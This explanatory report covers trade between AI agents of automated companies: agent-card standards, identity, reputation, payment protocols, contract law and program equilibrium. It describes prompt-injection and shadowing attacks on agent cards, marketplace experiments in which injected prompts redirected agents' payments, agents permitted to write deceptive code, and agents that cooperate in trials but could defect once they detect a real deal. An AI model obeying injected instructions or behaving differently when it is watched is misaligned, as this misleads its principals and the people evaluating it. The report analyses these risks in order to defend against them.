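The main standard for messages between agents is Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025 and now belongs to the Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body. A supplier that uses it puts an "agent card" at a fixed address on its website. The card lists the agent's name and skills, where to send work and how to log in. The buyer's agent fetches the card and can then send the supplier a task. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains that the buyer sees only the card, a task number and the task's progress, not the supplier's model, memory or tools.

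This works if the buyer already has the supplier's web address. For buyers who don't, A2A's *Agent Discovery* suggests curated catalogues. But Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide that A2A has no standard registry and no shared definitions of skills. One supplier's card might use "contract review" to mean a check for missing signatures, while another's might use it to mean a full legal opinion, so a language model's choice between them is a guess. IETF's *agent-uri* (2026), still a draft, proposes a common address format for agents.

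Criminals can also tamper with the card. In shadowing, a fraudster copies a trusted supplier's card and changes only the address, so the confidential contracts go to the fraudster. In context poisoning, a form of prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in the card's descriptions, and the buyer's model may follow them.

A digital signature helps with the first attack. The supplier signs the card with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that nobody has altered it. But a fraudster can sign a card too, so the buyer still has to check whether the key belongs to a firm that legally exists. A correctly signed card can also contain hidden instructions.

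It is hard to tell how much trade runs on A2A. Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations* (2026) counts the standard's supporters, and Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) mentions live use in supply chains and financial services. But a company can support A2A, or use it among its own agents, without buying anything through it. Neither source is independent, since both foundations have hosted the project.

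### Proving identity and authority

Human traders can look a company up in a public register. Firms generally have to register before they can use the courts, and trading partners rely on this when they sign contracts. Hadfield and Koh point out that AI agents have no equivalent register.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes three tools. Identity binding ties an agent's actions to a person or company. Certification lets a buyer check claims about an agent, for example that it deletes confidential information after a job. An agent ID is a unique identifier for one running instance of an agent, and can include both its identity binding and its certifications. Each instance has its own ID because two instances of the same model can have different owners, tools and histories.

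The binding need not be public. A trusted intermediary could hold the owner's name and release it only if, for example, the buyer needs to take legal action. Chan and colleagues illustrate their ideas with a company in which agents do the work, human managers review it, and every agent has at least one human who can answer for it. A fully automated company has no such managers, so its agents' IDs would have to lead to the company itself or to its owners. (Whether it must also tell trading partners that AI runs it is a separate legal question.)

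A certificate is only as reliable as the organisation that issues it. TRUSTe often certified websites' privacy policies without any checks. Chan and colleagues cite research from 2009 which found that sites certified by TRUSTe were significantly less trustworthy than uncertified ones. A likely reason is that untrustworthy sites had the most to gain from a certificate.

Verifying an agent's identity also doesn't show what it is authorized to do. An agent may belong to the buyer but have no permission to spend $4,500. The payment standards handle this problem better than the messaging standard does.

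### Why agents' reputations are unreliable

Human traders avoid people who have cheated others. This works because a person can't easily become somebody else, but an agent can change in several ways that mean its record no longer predicts its future behavior.

An AI agent's owner can copy it, which leaves it unclear whether the copies share one record or each start their own. The owner can also rename it after a fraud. Someone can create many false identities that vouch for one another, which computer scientists call a Sybil attack. Retraining or replacing the model can also make a record misleading, even if the owner means no harm. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 lost far more to fraudulent wholesalers in simulation than Opus 4.7 did, so a company that switched from 4.7 to 4.8 would have kept its good reputation while its buying got worse.

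Agent IDs would solve part of the identification problem. They could link an agent to the helpers it creates, so that it couldn't hide a fraud by splitting it into harmless-looking pieces and giving each to a different helper. An ID's certificate could lapse whenever the owner changes the agent's model. But an ID provides little information about a new agent, and thieves can steal IDs.

It may be more practical to attach a reputation to a company than to its agents. A company has to register and may own things that a court can seize, so it loses something by abandoning its name, whereas starting a new agent costs almost nothing. The owner would then have a reason to test a new model before letting it trade. This approach works less well if founding an automated company becomes nearly as cheap as starting an agent.

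Economists also argue that longer records are not always better. Hadfield and Koh cite research in which erasing old records stops buyers from crowding around a few suppliers with long, favourable histories. They also cite a model in which traders can tamper with their own records. In that model, cooperation always breaks down among long-lived traders but can sometimes survive among those that last for a moderate time. Software can run indefinitely, so protecting records from tampering matters more for agents than for people. Accurate records can also mislead if owners can sell their companies, since a fraudster could buy an old company for its good name.

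### How agents choose between offers

Shahidi and colleagues expected agents to gather quotes from many suppliers easily. Microsoft researchers Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market with AI agents on both sides. In the larger version, 100 customer agents dealt with 300 business agents, which represented Mexican restaurants in one setting and contractors in another. Each customer wanted one to three items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The agents could search, exchange messages, send and receive order proposals, and pay.

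A customer's gain from a purchase was

U = V × F − P

where V is the value of having the whole need met, P is the price, and F is 1 if the purchase includes everything the customer asked for and 0 otherwise. The researchers set V at twice the average price of the items. A meal that costs $11 on average is therefore worth $22. Paying $10 for it brings a gain of $12, but paying $10 at a restaurant without the requested outdoor seating brings a loss of $10.

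When the researchers gave each customer agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to the highest possible total gain for customers. Agents did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the list of search results grew from three businesses to a hundred, customers' total gain fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (on its minimal reasoning setting) and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they saw. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but this did not improve its choices.

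All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, choosing it in 60% to 100% of cases and almost never choosing the third. This bias gave the fastest business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. In some settings GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time. Suppliers in such a market would profit more from answering quickly than from improving their work.

A company could probably reduce this bias without a better model by using ordinary software to hold all the offers until a deadline and then show them to the agent together. The experiment gives some reason to expect this to help, because the leading models showed almost no preference for any position when they read a list of search results.

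The researchers also let some businesses cheat. These businesses advertised fake awards, posted fake reviews, spread frightening stories about competitors, or used prompt injection to tell customers' agents whom to choose. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected. Prompt injection often led GPT-4o and two small open models to send every payment to the cheating business, and the small models also fell for fake credentials and reviews.

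The models tested were from 2025, and the best of them already resisted most of the tricks. Newer models can still be cheated, as Opus 4.8 was. The experiment also doesn't closely resemble trade between companies. The buyers were consumers, and no agent learned from earlier purchases, so sellers who cheated never lost repeat business.

### Bargaining between unequal agents

A company with a weak model may pay more than a company with a strong one. Hadfield and Koh cite a 2025 study by Zhu and colleagues, which found "large disparities" in the deals that different AI agents obtained. They also cite a 2024 study by Deng and colleagues, which found that language models' bargaining broadly matched a standard theory by the economist Ariel Rubinstein.

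In Rubinstein's model, two sides take turns to propose how to divide a gain, and each values the gain less after every round of delay. Let δ₁ be the fraction of its value that the first proposer keeps per round, and δ₂ the fraction for the other side. The first proposer's share is

(1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

Suppose the contract reviews are worth $6,000 to the buyer and cost the supplier $3,000 to produce, leaving $3,000 to divide. If each round of delay leaves a deal worth 90% as much to both sides, the first proposer gets about 53%, or $1,580. If the other side is slightly more patient and its figure is 99%, the first proposer's share falls to about 9%, or $275.

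The owner of an AI agent may be able to choose precisely how patient it is in negotiations, which people cannot do with human negotiators. Each side's owner then has a reason to make their agent tougher, which Hadfield and Koh call a possible "race to the bottom". If each agent refuses to accept less than 60% of the gain, they never agree and the $3,000 is lost.

A stronger agent might also win by attacking instead of bargaining. Chan and colleagues suggest that weak agents may be more vulnerable to prompt injection from strong ones, so an owner might allow an agent to deal only with agents no stronger than itself. This rule would require trustworthy certificates of ability, and it would cut companies with weak agents off from suppliers with the best models, whose work they may need most.

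### Paying

Card payments are normally designed for a person who clicks "buy" on a trusted website. Google designed the Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, for purchases by agents, and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry association that develops authentication standards (Google, *We’re donating Agent Payments Protocol to the FIDO Alliance*).

AP2 relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what an agent may do. A checkout mandate shows the seller that the agent may buy something, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies that it may pay. Each can begin as an "open" mandate that sets limits, which the agent later turns into a "closed" one for a particular order. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the purchase of the contract reviews could go as follows:

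1. A person with authority over the buyer's money approves the limits on a screen, for example $4,500 for contract reviews by Friday, and signs the open mandates. These include the agent's public key, so another agent can't use them.
2. The supplier signs an order for 300 reviews at $4,500.
3. The buyer's agent writes closed mandates for that order and signs them. They include a hash, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed the order.
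4. The company that holds the buyer's payment details checks the payment mandate against the limits and releases a payment credential.
5. The supplier checks the checkout mandate, and its payment processor takes the money.
6. The supplier and the processor return signed receipts.

Ordinary deterministic software has to run the approval screen and all the checks. A supplier may talk the buyer's agent into a poor deal, but it can't get this software to approve spending over the budget. The payment mandate, which contains the budget, goes to the payment companies, so the supplier's sales agent doesn't need to see the budget during bargaining.

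The agent must not use the same open mandates for a second order unless the first fails. This rule guards against double spending only if the agent obeys it, so a careful payment company would keep its own record of used mandates.

The first step is awkward for a fully automated company because AP2 is designed for a human user to consent. An owner could sign a mandate letting an agent spend up to $50,000 a month on anything the business needs, but such a broad limit would prevent few mistakes. AP2's designers recommend the shortest expiry date that lets the agent finish its task. They also left out any way for one agent to pass a mandate to another, which a company with separate purchasing and finance agents would want. And a mandate shows only that the agent had permission. Every signature will still be valid if prompt injection leads the agent to choose a dishonest supplier within its limits.

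The Agentic Commerce Protocol, or ACP, is more clearly a consumer product. Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol* describes it as a standard by Stripe, OpenAI and Meta for agents that complete purchases on behalf of buyers. Under OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*, the customer saves a payment method in ChatGPT. OpenAI sends the seller's payment processor a single-use authorisation with limits, receives a token and passes it to the seller, which takes the payment as usual. An automated company could sell to consumers this way, but it would be an odd way to buy legal services from another company.

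Measured use of ACP has been small. According to Eco, a payments company, OpenAI retired ChatGPT's Instant Checkout in March 2026 after only about a dozen merchants on Shopify had used it, though the protocol survived. OpenAI tried again in November with a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the customer's card details (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). The wallet requires a security check on every purchase and was first offered to US subscribers on one of the more expensive plans. These checks suit consumers, but they would slow down a company whose agents make thousands of small payments if a person had to respond each time.

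x402 is the nearest of these standards to payment between machines. It takes its name from the web's long-unused response code 402, "Payment Required". An agent asks a server for some data or a service, and the server replies with a price. The agent then repeats its request with a signed payment attached, usually in a digital currency tied to the dollar. It needs no account with the seller. AP2 provides sample code for an agent that pays through x402 with no human present, so a company could combine the two.

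| Standard | What it does | Main intended users | What trade between companies would still need |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2A | Carries tasks, messages and results | Any two agents | A supplier directory, shared descriptions of services and a way to pay |
| AP2 | Proves that an agent may buy and pay | Shoppers' agents | Passing authority between agents, invoices and credit |
| ACP | Lets an agent use a shop's checkout | Shoppers' agents | Negotiated prices, purchase orders and company accounts |
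| x402 | Pays for a single web request | Software that buys online services | Refunds, credit and proof of authority |

Companies often pay each other by bank transfer weeks after delivery, but AP2's first version supports cards, with bank transfers planned for later. The rules could still change a good deal, as FIDO's payments working group is developing new specifications partly from AP2. FIDO Alliance lists members from Mastercard and Visa as the group's chairs. PYMNTS's *The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards* (2026) warns merchants not to wait for a single protocol to win, because one probably won't.

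### Delivery and disputes

Once the supplier accepts the job, its system reports progress through A2A. A task may be waiting, under way, or paused because the supplier needs more information or permission. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected, and the buyer receives the results as "artifacts", such as marked-up contracts. A2A allows the supplier's system to send the same notice more than once, so a buyer that pays whenever it receives a "completed" notice could pay twice unless it checks the task number.

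"Completed" is also only the supplier's own description. The buyer can test software by running it, but a clause missed in a contract review may cause no trouble for years. The buyer can take two precautions, though neither catches a rare but ruinous mistake. It can include a few contracts with known faults and see whether the supplier finds them. It can also pay for each review separately, which x402 makes practical. The buyer then risks $15 at a time instead of $4,500, and the supplier has a reason to keep working well as long as it expects more orders.

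If the companies have a dispute, AP2's mandates and receipts can show what the buyer authorised, what the supplier offered and what each payment company approved. These records would quickly settle a claim that the agent had no permission to buy. They are much less useful if the supplier reviewed all 300 contracts badly, because both sides would agree about the order and the payment. The AP2 specification leaves out the process for resolving disputes, and whether the agents' agreement legally binds the companies is a separate question.

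Card companies give consumers some protection, and ChatGPT Wallet preserves it for eligible disputes. A company that pays in digital currency may have none unless the seller agrees to a refund. Chan and colleagues propose rollbacks, which would void or undo an agent's actions. A rollback could return the $4,500, but a dishonest supplier could still keep the contents of 300 confidential contracts.

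*Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents do not yet form a society, however often they interact, if they deal through improvised channels and have no common rules or way to resolve disputes. In the researchers' view, a platform can provide what is missing by setting the rules of interaction and penalising manipulation. The platform's owner would then have considerable power over the companies that trade there.

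### Building a separate market for agents

Tomasev and colleagues propose deliberately designing the digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another, before such markets develop by accident. Their paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), calls a linked set of these markets a "sandbox economy" and defines its permeability as the degree to which events inside it can affect the outside world, and vice versa.

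A market would be fairly impermeable if agents could trade only credits for computing power and could never exchange them for money. AP2 and ACP support payment with ordinary bank cards, which makes a market highly permeable. Tomasev and colleagues accept that a completely sealed sandbox would have no value to people. They want safeguards in place from the start because agents can make thousands of decisions in an instant, too fast for people to supervise.

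Such safeguards can make a permeable market less permeable. A limit on how much money can leave the market each hour would give people time to notice a fraud. Chan and colleagues suggest separate channels for agents' traffic, so that if malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, a payment service could shut those channels and keep serving its human customers.

Controls on money would contain only some of the damage. The 300 contracts in the example bind the buyer to landlords, suppliers and customers outside the market, so the damage from a missed clause reaches the human economy even if every payment stays inside the sandbox.

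## Contracts and binding commitments between automated companies

If a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent agree on 300 contract reviews for $4,500, the two companies would have a contract in most of the United States, even if no person had read the terms. It is less clear who bears the loss if one of the agents made a mistake, and a lawsuit over $4,500 could easily cost more than it recovers. Automated companies therefore have a reason to look for ways to make promises binding without a court. One old way is to use deposits, and a newer one, possible only for software, is to have a program read its partner's code before it decides what to do.

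### Why a deal between two programs can be a contract

The American rule on contracts made by software predates AI agents. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout*, 49 of the 50 states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute from 1999. Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* identifies New York as the exception. Under section 14 of the act, "electronic agents", which can be very simple programs, can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the resulting terms, as Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* words it. Contract law normally requires an intention to make a deal, and here the intention comes from the decision to program and use the software. Ordinary contract law, rather than section 14, determines the terms.

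UNCITRAL, the United Nations' commission on trade law, approved a template for national laws on automated contracts in July 2024. This model law binds nobody until a country enacts it. The model law expressly covers systems that may give different outputs for the same input, as language models do (UNCITRAL, 2025). A court applying it could not refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it, because its terms consist of computer code, or because they depend on changing data such as a market price.

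Each act of the software must also be attributed to somebody. The companies can agree in advance how to do this. If they haven't, the model law attributes the act to the person who used the system for that purpose, even if the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL regards automated systems as tools with no will or legal personality of their own. A registered company is a legal person, so the rule works for an automated company even if it has no human managers. It would not work for an agent that had no owner and traded from its own digital wallet.

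In August 2026, a US appeals court lifted an order that had stopped Perplexity's AI assistant from shopping on Amazon for its users. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports the court's view that Perplexity does not itself "access" Amazon's computers through the assistant. The ruling concerns computer-access law, and the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026) notes that retailers can still sue over agents under contract or tort law.

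Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission seeks to address legal uncertainty of AI-driven automated contracts*, reported that the European Commission was still weighing its options in August 2025, including using the UN model law and publishing voluntary contract terms. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) have since drafted such terms in *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, but the European Law Institute had not adopted them as of May 2026.

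### When the agent makes a mistake

The best-known case so far involved two trading programs in Singapore. Because of a programming error, a buyer's program accepted a price for cryptocurrency that was about 250 times the market rate. The exchange, Quoine, reversed the trades, and the seller, B2C2, sued. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of the judges held Quoine liable for the reversal.

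The majority's test depends on what the programmer knew. According to WongPartnership's *Singapore Court of Appeal Clarifies Application of Unilateral Mistake in Algorithmic Trading*, the mistake would have mattered if the seller's programmer had known, or should have known, that only a mistaken buyer would accept such an offer, and had acted to take advantage of this. The test covers the programmer's knowledge from the writing of the program until the programs make the contract. The court found that B2C2 had no such knowledge. Lord Mance dissented. *Algorithmic Contracts* explains that he would have let a court set the contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have seen an obvious and fundamental error.

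The majority's test suits a program whose author wrote the prices into it. A language model sets its price during the negotiation, and its developer may know nothing about the trade. But the model's written reasoning might identify the other side's mistake and include a plan to exploit it. It is uncertain whether a court would treat that reasoning as the company's knowledge. Mance's test would be easier to apply to AI agents because it would not require finding a human mind behind the offer.

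UNCITRAL's model law has a similar optional rule. A company can't rely on an action by the other side's software if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the company knew or should have known this. If the supplier's agent offers 300 reviews for $45 when it meant $4,500, the buyer probably could not hold the supplier to the offer. But if the agent merely bargained badly and settled for $3,900, the buyer would have no reason to suspect anything and the deal would stand. The American statute also has a rule for errors, but it protects only individuals who make them while dealing with a machine, so an automated company could not use it.

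An agent can also understand a deal but have no permission to make it. Under the doctrine of apparent authority, a company may have to honour such a deal if its own conduct led the other side reasonably to believe that the agent had permission. Hinojosa's *The Bot Gave Away the Store* discusses a customer who reportedly spent an hour talking a small British firm's chatbot into an 80% discount, then ordered goods worth thousands of pounds. The firm cancelled the order. The story comes from a social media post, and a customer who spent an hour persuading the chatbot would find it hard to argue that the discount looked authorised.

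An automated company has to choose between protecting its bargaining position and protecting itself against deals its agent had no authority to make. If a buyer uses AP2 to hide its agent's budget from a supplier during bargaining, it will struggle to argue later that the supplier should have known the agent had exceeded it.

The American Arbitration Association's *When AI Agents Transact, What Happens Next?*, from April 2026, warns that courts will apply doctrines that weren't designed for autonomous agents, with costly and unpredictable results. The association is paid to resolve disputes out of court, so it has an interest in this conclusion. It proposes the Legal Context Protocol, a standard for attaching legal terms to agents' transactions. Its *Who Governs Contracts Between AI Agents?* presents the protocol as a way to settle such matters before disputes become common. Two companies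 could do something similar with an ordinary framework contract that specifies who pays for an agent's mistakes.

### Enforcing a deal without a court

Suppose two delivery companies, A and B, are deciding whether to share their warehouses. Each can open its best space to the other (cooperate), or use the other's space while keeping its own best space to itself (defect). The payoffs are the same as in the prisoner's dilemma in the first section. Each company gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

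A deposit can change each company's best choice. Each company pays 3 to a neutral third party, and a company that defects loses its deposit to the other. If both defect, they swap deposits.

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 3, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 3 | 1, 1 |

Cooperating is now better for each company, whatever the other does. Any deposit above 2 has this effect, because a company can never gain more than 2 by defecting.

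*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (2022) is an early study of AI agents that learn by trial and error and can agree to binding payments that depend on what each of them does. It proves that, if the agents can observe everything and have enough kinds of contract to choose from, every stable outcome is the best one for the group as a whole. Contracts also improved results in simulated problems such as traffic and the use of a shared resource. The payments in these simulations always went through and nobody disputed the facts, so the paper shows that enforceable contracts are useful but not how to enforce them. Unenforced promises are a poor substitute because AI agents may break them, as they have in some simulated markets.

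Deposits tie up money. A company with a thousand trading partners might need a thousand deposits, although its capital can also serve as security for its promises. Deposits also reward false accusations, because A receives 3 if it can persuade the third party that B defected. If a forfeited deposit went to charity, A would gain nothing by lying, but it would also get no compensation for a real breach.

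Escrow works in a similar way when one company pays and the other delivers. The contract-review buyer could give $4,500 to a third party, which would pay the supplier once the work was done. If the buyer decides whether the work is satisfactory, it can refuse to release the money even when the work is good. If delivery alone releases the money, the supplier can send anything and still be paid. The third party therefore has to check the work itself, which costs money, or the companies have to find a measure of quality that neither can manipulate.

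A smart contract replaces the third party with a program that carries out some or all of a contract automatically. It usually runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single participant controls. The delivery companies could send their deposits to such a program, which would check the warehouse doors' electronic logs each night and pay out accordingly. UNCITRAL distinguishes code that contains the terms of a contract from code that only carries out terms agreed elsewhere. This distinction could decide a dispute over a programming error, because a judge can compare the code with a separate written agreement and correct the result. Without one, it is harder to prove that the companies meant something other than what the code does.

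### Why contracts cannot cover every case

Suppose a flood closes A's warehouse for a week. The door logs record that B's vans couldn't get in, so the smart contract gives B the deposit. A judge would probably excuse A, but the program has no instruction about floods. The companies could add one and still have left out other events, such as strikes. Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't cover everything that could happen, and nearly all real contracts are incomplete.

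AI agents make the problem worse. Hadfield and Koh liken training an AI agent to writing an incomplete contract, because a developer can't specify the right reward for every situation. When something happens that the warehouse contract doesn't cover, A may have no good way to predict how B's agents will respond, and it can't rely on the informal understandings that fill such gaps between people.

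The companies could appoint an arbitrator, human or AI, to decide cases the contract leaves open. Each would then have to trust the arbitrator, although the smart contract was supposed to remove the need for trust. Fully automatic enforcement is therefore best suited to promises that a machine can check and that rarely need exceptions, such as paying on a certain date. An agreement to share warehouses is harder to enforce this way, and one that depends on the quality of legal work is harder still.

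### Programs that read each other

Program equilibrium, which Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004, changes what each side knows instead of changing the payoffs as deposits do. Each delivery company uses a program to make its decision, and each program receives the other's source code before it chooses. The two programs are in equilibrium if neither company could do better by replacing only its own program.

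The simplest program that can achieve cooperation follows this rule:

*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

If both companies submit this program, the two copies detect that they match and cooperate, so each company gets 3. If A switches to any other program, B's program detects the difference and defects, so A gets 1 if its new program defects and 0 if it cooperates. Either way, A gets less than 3, and the same holds for B if it deviates. This works even if the companies meet only once, whereas cooperating until the other side defects works only in a repeated game.

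Visible code makes cooperation possible but doesn't guarantee it. If B's program always defects, A can't get a payoff above 1 whatever program it submits, so two programs that always defect are also an equilibrium.

The matching rule is also fragile. If B's engineers add a blank line or rename a variable, the programs no longer match and both companies get 1, although both wanted to cooperate. The companies would have to agree on the exact text in advance and make every later correction to both programs at the same time.

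### Two repairs

Barasz, Christiano and four co-authors proposed in 2014 that a program should look at what its partner will do and ignore how its code is written. Their program searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it defects. It may seem that two such programs would wait for each other forever, but a result in logic called Löb's theorem shows that they cooperate:

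1. Suppose there is a proof that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program would find this proof and therefore cooperate.
3. So the logical system can show that if the statement "both programs cooperate" has a proof, then it is true.
4. By Löb's theorem, whenever a system can show this about a statement, it can prove the statement itself.
5. The proof therefore exists, each program finds it, and both cooperate.

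Blank lines and variable names don't affect the argument. A program that always defects can't exploit this one either, because no valid proof of its cooperation exists. A stricter version also checks that its partner would defect against an unconditional defector, so it defects against programs that cooperate with everyone.

In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a fix that replaces the proof with a simulation. A program that ran its partner's code and copied the result would run forever if the partner did the same, since each simulation would contain another one. Oesterheld's program avoids this by cooperating immediately with a small probability, say 5%. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies what that program does. When two of these programs meet, the chain of simulations ends after about 20 levels on average. The innermost program cooperates and each one above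 it copies that move, so each company gets 3. Against Oesterheld's program, a program that always defects would get 5 in one case out of twenty and 1 in the rest, an average of 1.2.

| Program | When it cooperates | If the partner's code differs slightly | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | The two texts are identical | Both defect | Any edit breaks it |
| Proof-based | It can prove that the partner will cooperate | Still works | Proofs about ordinary programs are hard to find |
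| Simulation-based | Its simulated partner cooperates, or by a small chance | Still works | The partner must not be able to recognise a simulation |

In *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, Glass (2026) considers it hopeless in practice to verify an arbitrary program whose author may be hostile. Proofs have so far worked only for programs in a special logical language. In a 2013 tournament, entrants could submit any program, and each program received its opponent's code. Attempts to analyse the code went so badly that the top three entries ignored it and played at random. But a company that wants to cooperate has good reason to submit a program that is easy to check, and its partner can refuse to deal with anything else, so the difficulty of checking hostile code would matter much less.

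### What carries over to companies run by language models

A language model's behavior depends on hundreds of billions of numerical weights, together with its instructions, tools and memory. It has no source code that explains its decisions. Developers usually keep the weights of their best models secret because they are valuable. Publishing them would not help much, because how and why such networks work is still largely mysterious, as Hadfield and Koh note. A company could also show its partner one model and switch to another an hour later.

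The proof-based approach is unavailable because nobody can currently prove that a large language model will keep a promise. Simulation looks more promising. B could let A run a copy of B's agent through a few hundred imaginary warehouse disputes to see how it behaves. This would reveal some information about B's business, and it would be useful only if the agent behaved the same way in a real dispute. An agent that can tell a trial from a real deal could cooperate in the trial and defect afterwards. Claude Fable 5.2 suspected during its vending-machine test that its trading partners were fake.

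A company can avoid much of this by having its language model write a short, ordinary program that makes the decision instead. The partner can read the program, and both companies can deposit their programs with a neutral party that won't accept changes. But the promise then covers only what the program controls. B's program might open the warehouse doors every morning as agreed while another of B's agents sends the loading staff home. So a company would have to find a decision that is important enough to commit to but simple enough for a short program to control completely.

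### Tests with visible code

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested whether language models can do this. They first showed a model the code of one of 239 strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked it to predict whether the strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. OpenAI's o4-mini, the best of the models, was right 88% of the time with comments and strategy names removed, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. The models did significantly worse on programs that involve chance, which matters for Oesterheld's approach because his program relies on chance.

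The researchers then had agents built on Kimi K2, an open-weight Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. They played ten matches, and after each one, each agent saw its opponent's code and could rewrite its own. The researchers told one group of agents only to maximise their score, told a second group to also avoid deception and exploitation, and allowed a third to deceive. The deceptive agents wrote misleading code but did not clearly outscore their opponents, and the cooperative agents lost only a moderate amount to them.

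The agents' programs inspected the opponent's code most in the first match and much less afterwards. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled on simple strategies that repay cooperation with cooperation and defection with defection. This is closer to ordinary reciprocity than to program equilibrium. Visible code may add little for companies that expect to deal with each other often, and would be more useful for a single large transaction.

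Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also used the scores to simulate a population in which successful types spread. In the prisoner's dilemma, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over, depending on the starting mix. The plain score-maximisers always took over in a second game, where players moved around a grid collecting coins and could take coins that cost the other player points. So the ability to read code doesn't ensure that cooperative companies survive. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also cite an earlier experiment in which learning agents that could see into each other failed to cooperate at all.

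Glass replaced code with plain English. One player has 60 units and either splits them equally or keeps everything. Each player's strategy is a short document that everyone can see. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both documents and decides what the first player's strategy implies. Nine strategies played each other, and themselves, in both roles.

The winning strategy, with 59.1 points, shares with exactly those players that would share with it. A strategy that always shares came eighth with 48.1, and one that always keeps everything came last with 40.4. When two copies of the winning strategy meet, the rule is circular, because it is satisfied whether both share or both refuse. Claude chose sharing. Löb's theorem settles the same circularity in Barasz and colleagues' programs, but here the judge's inclination settles it, so another judge might choose differently. GPT-5.6 Sol agreed with Claude on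 79 of the 81 decisions, and Claude Fable 5 agreed on 78. This also gives some hope that an AI arbitrator could interpret incomplete contracts consistently, though none of these strategies was designed to fool the judge.

The game also favoured cooperation. Extra units are worth less to a player that already has many, so sharing gives the recipient about five times what the giver loses. In the warehouse example, A's cooperation gives B only 1.5 times what A loses if B cooperates, and 4 times if B defects. More importantly, the document always determined what a player did, whereas a real company could publish a policy and instruct its agents to ignore it.

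Two of the most successful strategies treated players that share with everyone differently. One refused to share with them because they support defectors, while the other punished anyone who took from them. When Glass simulated populations under strong selection, the stricter norm prevailed from about 80% of starting mixes, and unconditional sharers died out. Automated companies could become similarly harsh if they judged partners by whom else those partners traded with. A supplier that served everyone might then lose its other customers because one was dishonest.

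### Cooperation between copies of one model

If both delivery companies use the same AI model, they may be able to cooperate without reading any code. A's agent could reason that an identical agent in the same position will make the same decision. The only possible outcomes are then 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, so it should cooperate.

But copies with different instructions won't always agree. Suppose B's agent makes the same choice as A's with probability p, whichever choice that is. If A's agent treats its own choice as evidence about B's, it expects 3p from cooperating and p + 5(1 − p) from defecting. Cooperating is better if p is more than 5/7, or about 71%.

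Decision theorists disagree about whether this reasoning is valid. According to causal decision theory, A's choice can't affect what B's agent does, so A gains 1 or 2 by defecting, whatever B's agent chooses. Defenders of functional decision theory reply that A's agent is effectively choosing for every system that runs the same decision procedure. The dispute matters less when programs are visible, because changing A's program then affects what B's program does. Glass presents his results as favouring functional decision theory, but a causal reasoner could also choose a conditional strategy if it knew others would read its strategy.

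Eight of Glass's nine strategies shared with their own copies, and the exception never shares with anyone. The judge applied the same text on both sides, so this isn't good evidence about companies whose agents have competing instructions. Companies would also find it hard to confirm that they use the same model. Oesterheld and colleagues have studied agents that learn only roughly how similar they are and cooperate if they are similar enough. Two companies could approximate this by comparing their agents' answers to test cases, although a dishonest company could imitate the expected answers.

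### Threats, races and cartels

Visible programs can enforce an unfair deal just as firmly as a fair one. Suppose A publishes a program that always defects unless B's program opens B's warehouses every week while accepting that A will open its warehouses only every other week. If B accepts, A averages 4 a week and B averages 1.5. B does better to accept, because it gets at most 1 if it refuses. The threat works because A's program will defect if B refuses, whereas a human manager might back down, since both companies would be better off sharing.

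But B could publish the same demand at the same time. Neither program would find what it requires, so both would defect and each company would get 1. Whoever commits first has the advantage, so each company has a reason to commit before it knows much about the other, or even before it has properly tested its own program. Researchers call this a commitment race. Automated companies could be especially prone to it because they can write and publish a program in seconds.

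B can defend itself by publishing a program that rejects any unequal split. If A sees this program in time, it has nothing to gain from its demand. B can also refuse to read A's program. Hadfield and Koh suggest that agents might choose, for strategic reasons, not to store information. A threat can't influence a company that never learns of it, an advantage of ignorance that the economist Thomas Schelling described in 1960. But a fair offer can't influence that company either, and if A has already committed itself, B's ignorance means that both companies lose the gains from sharing.

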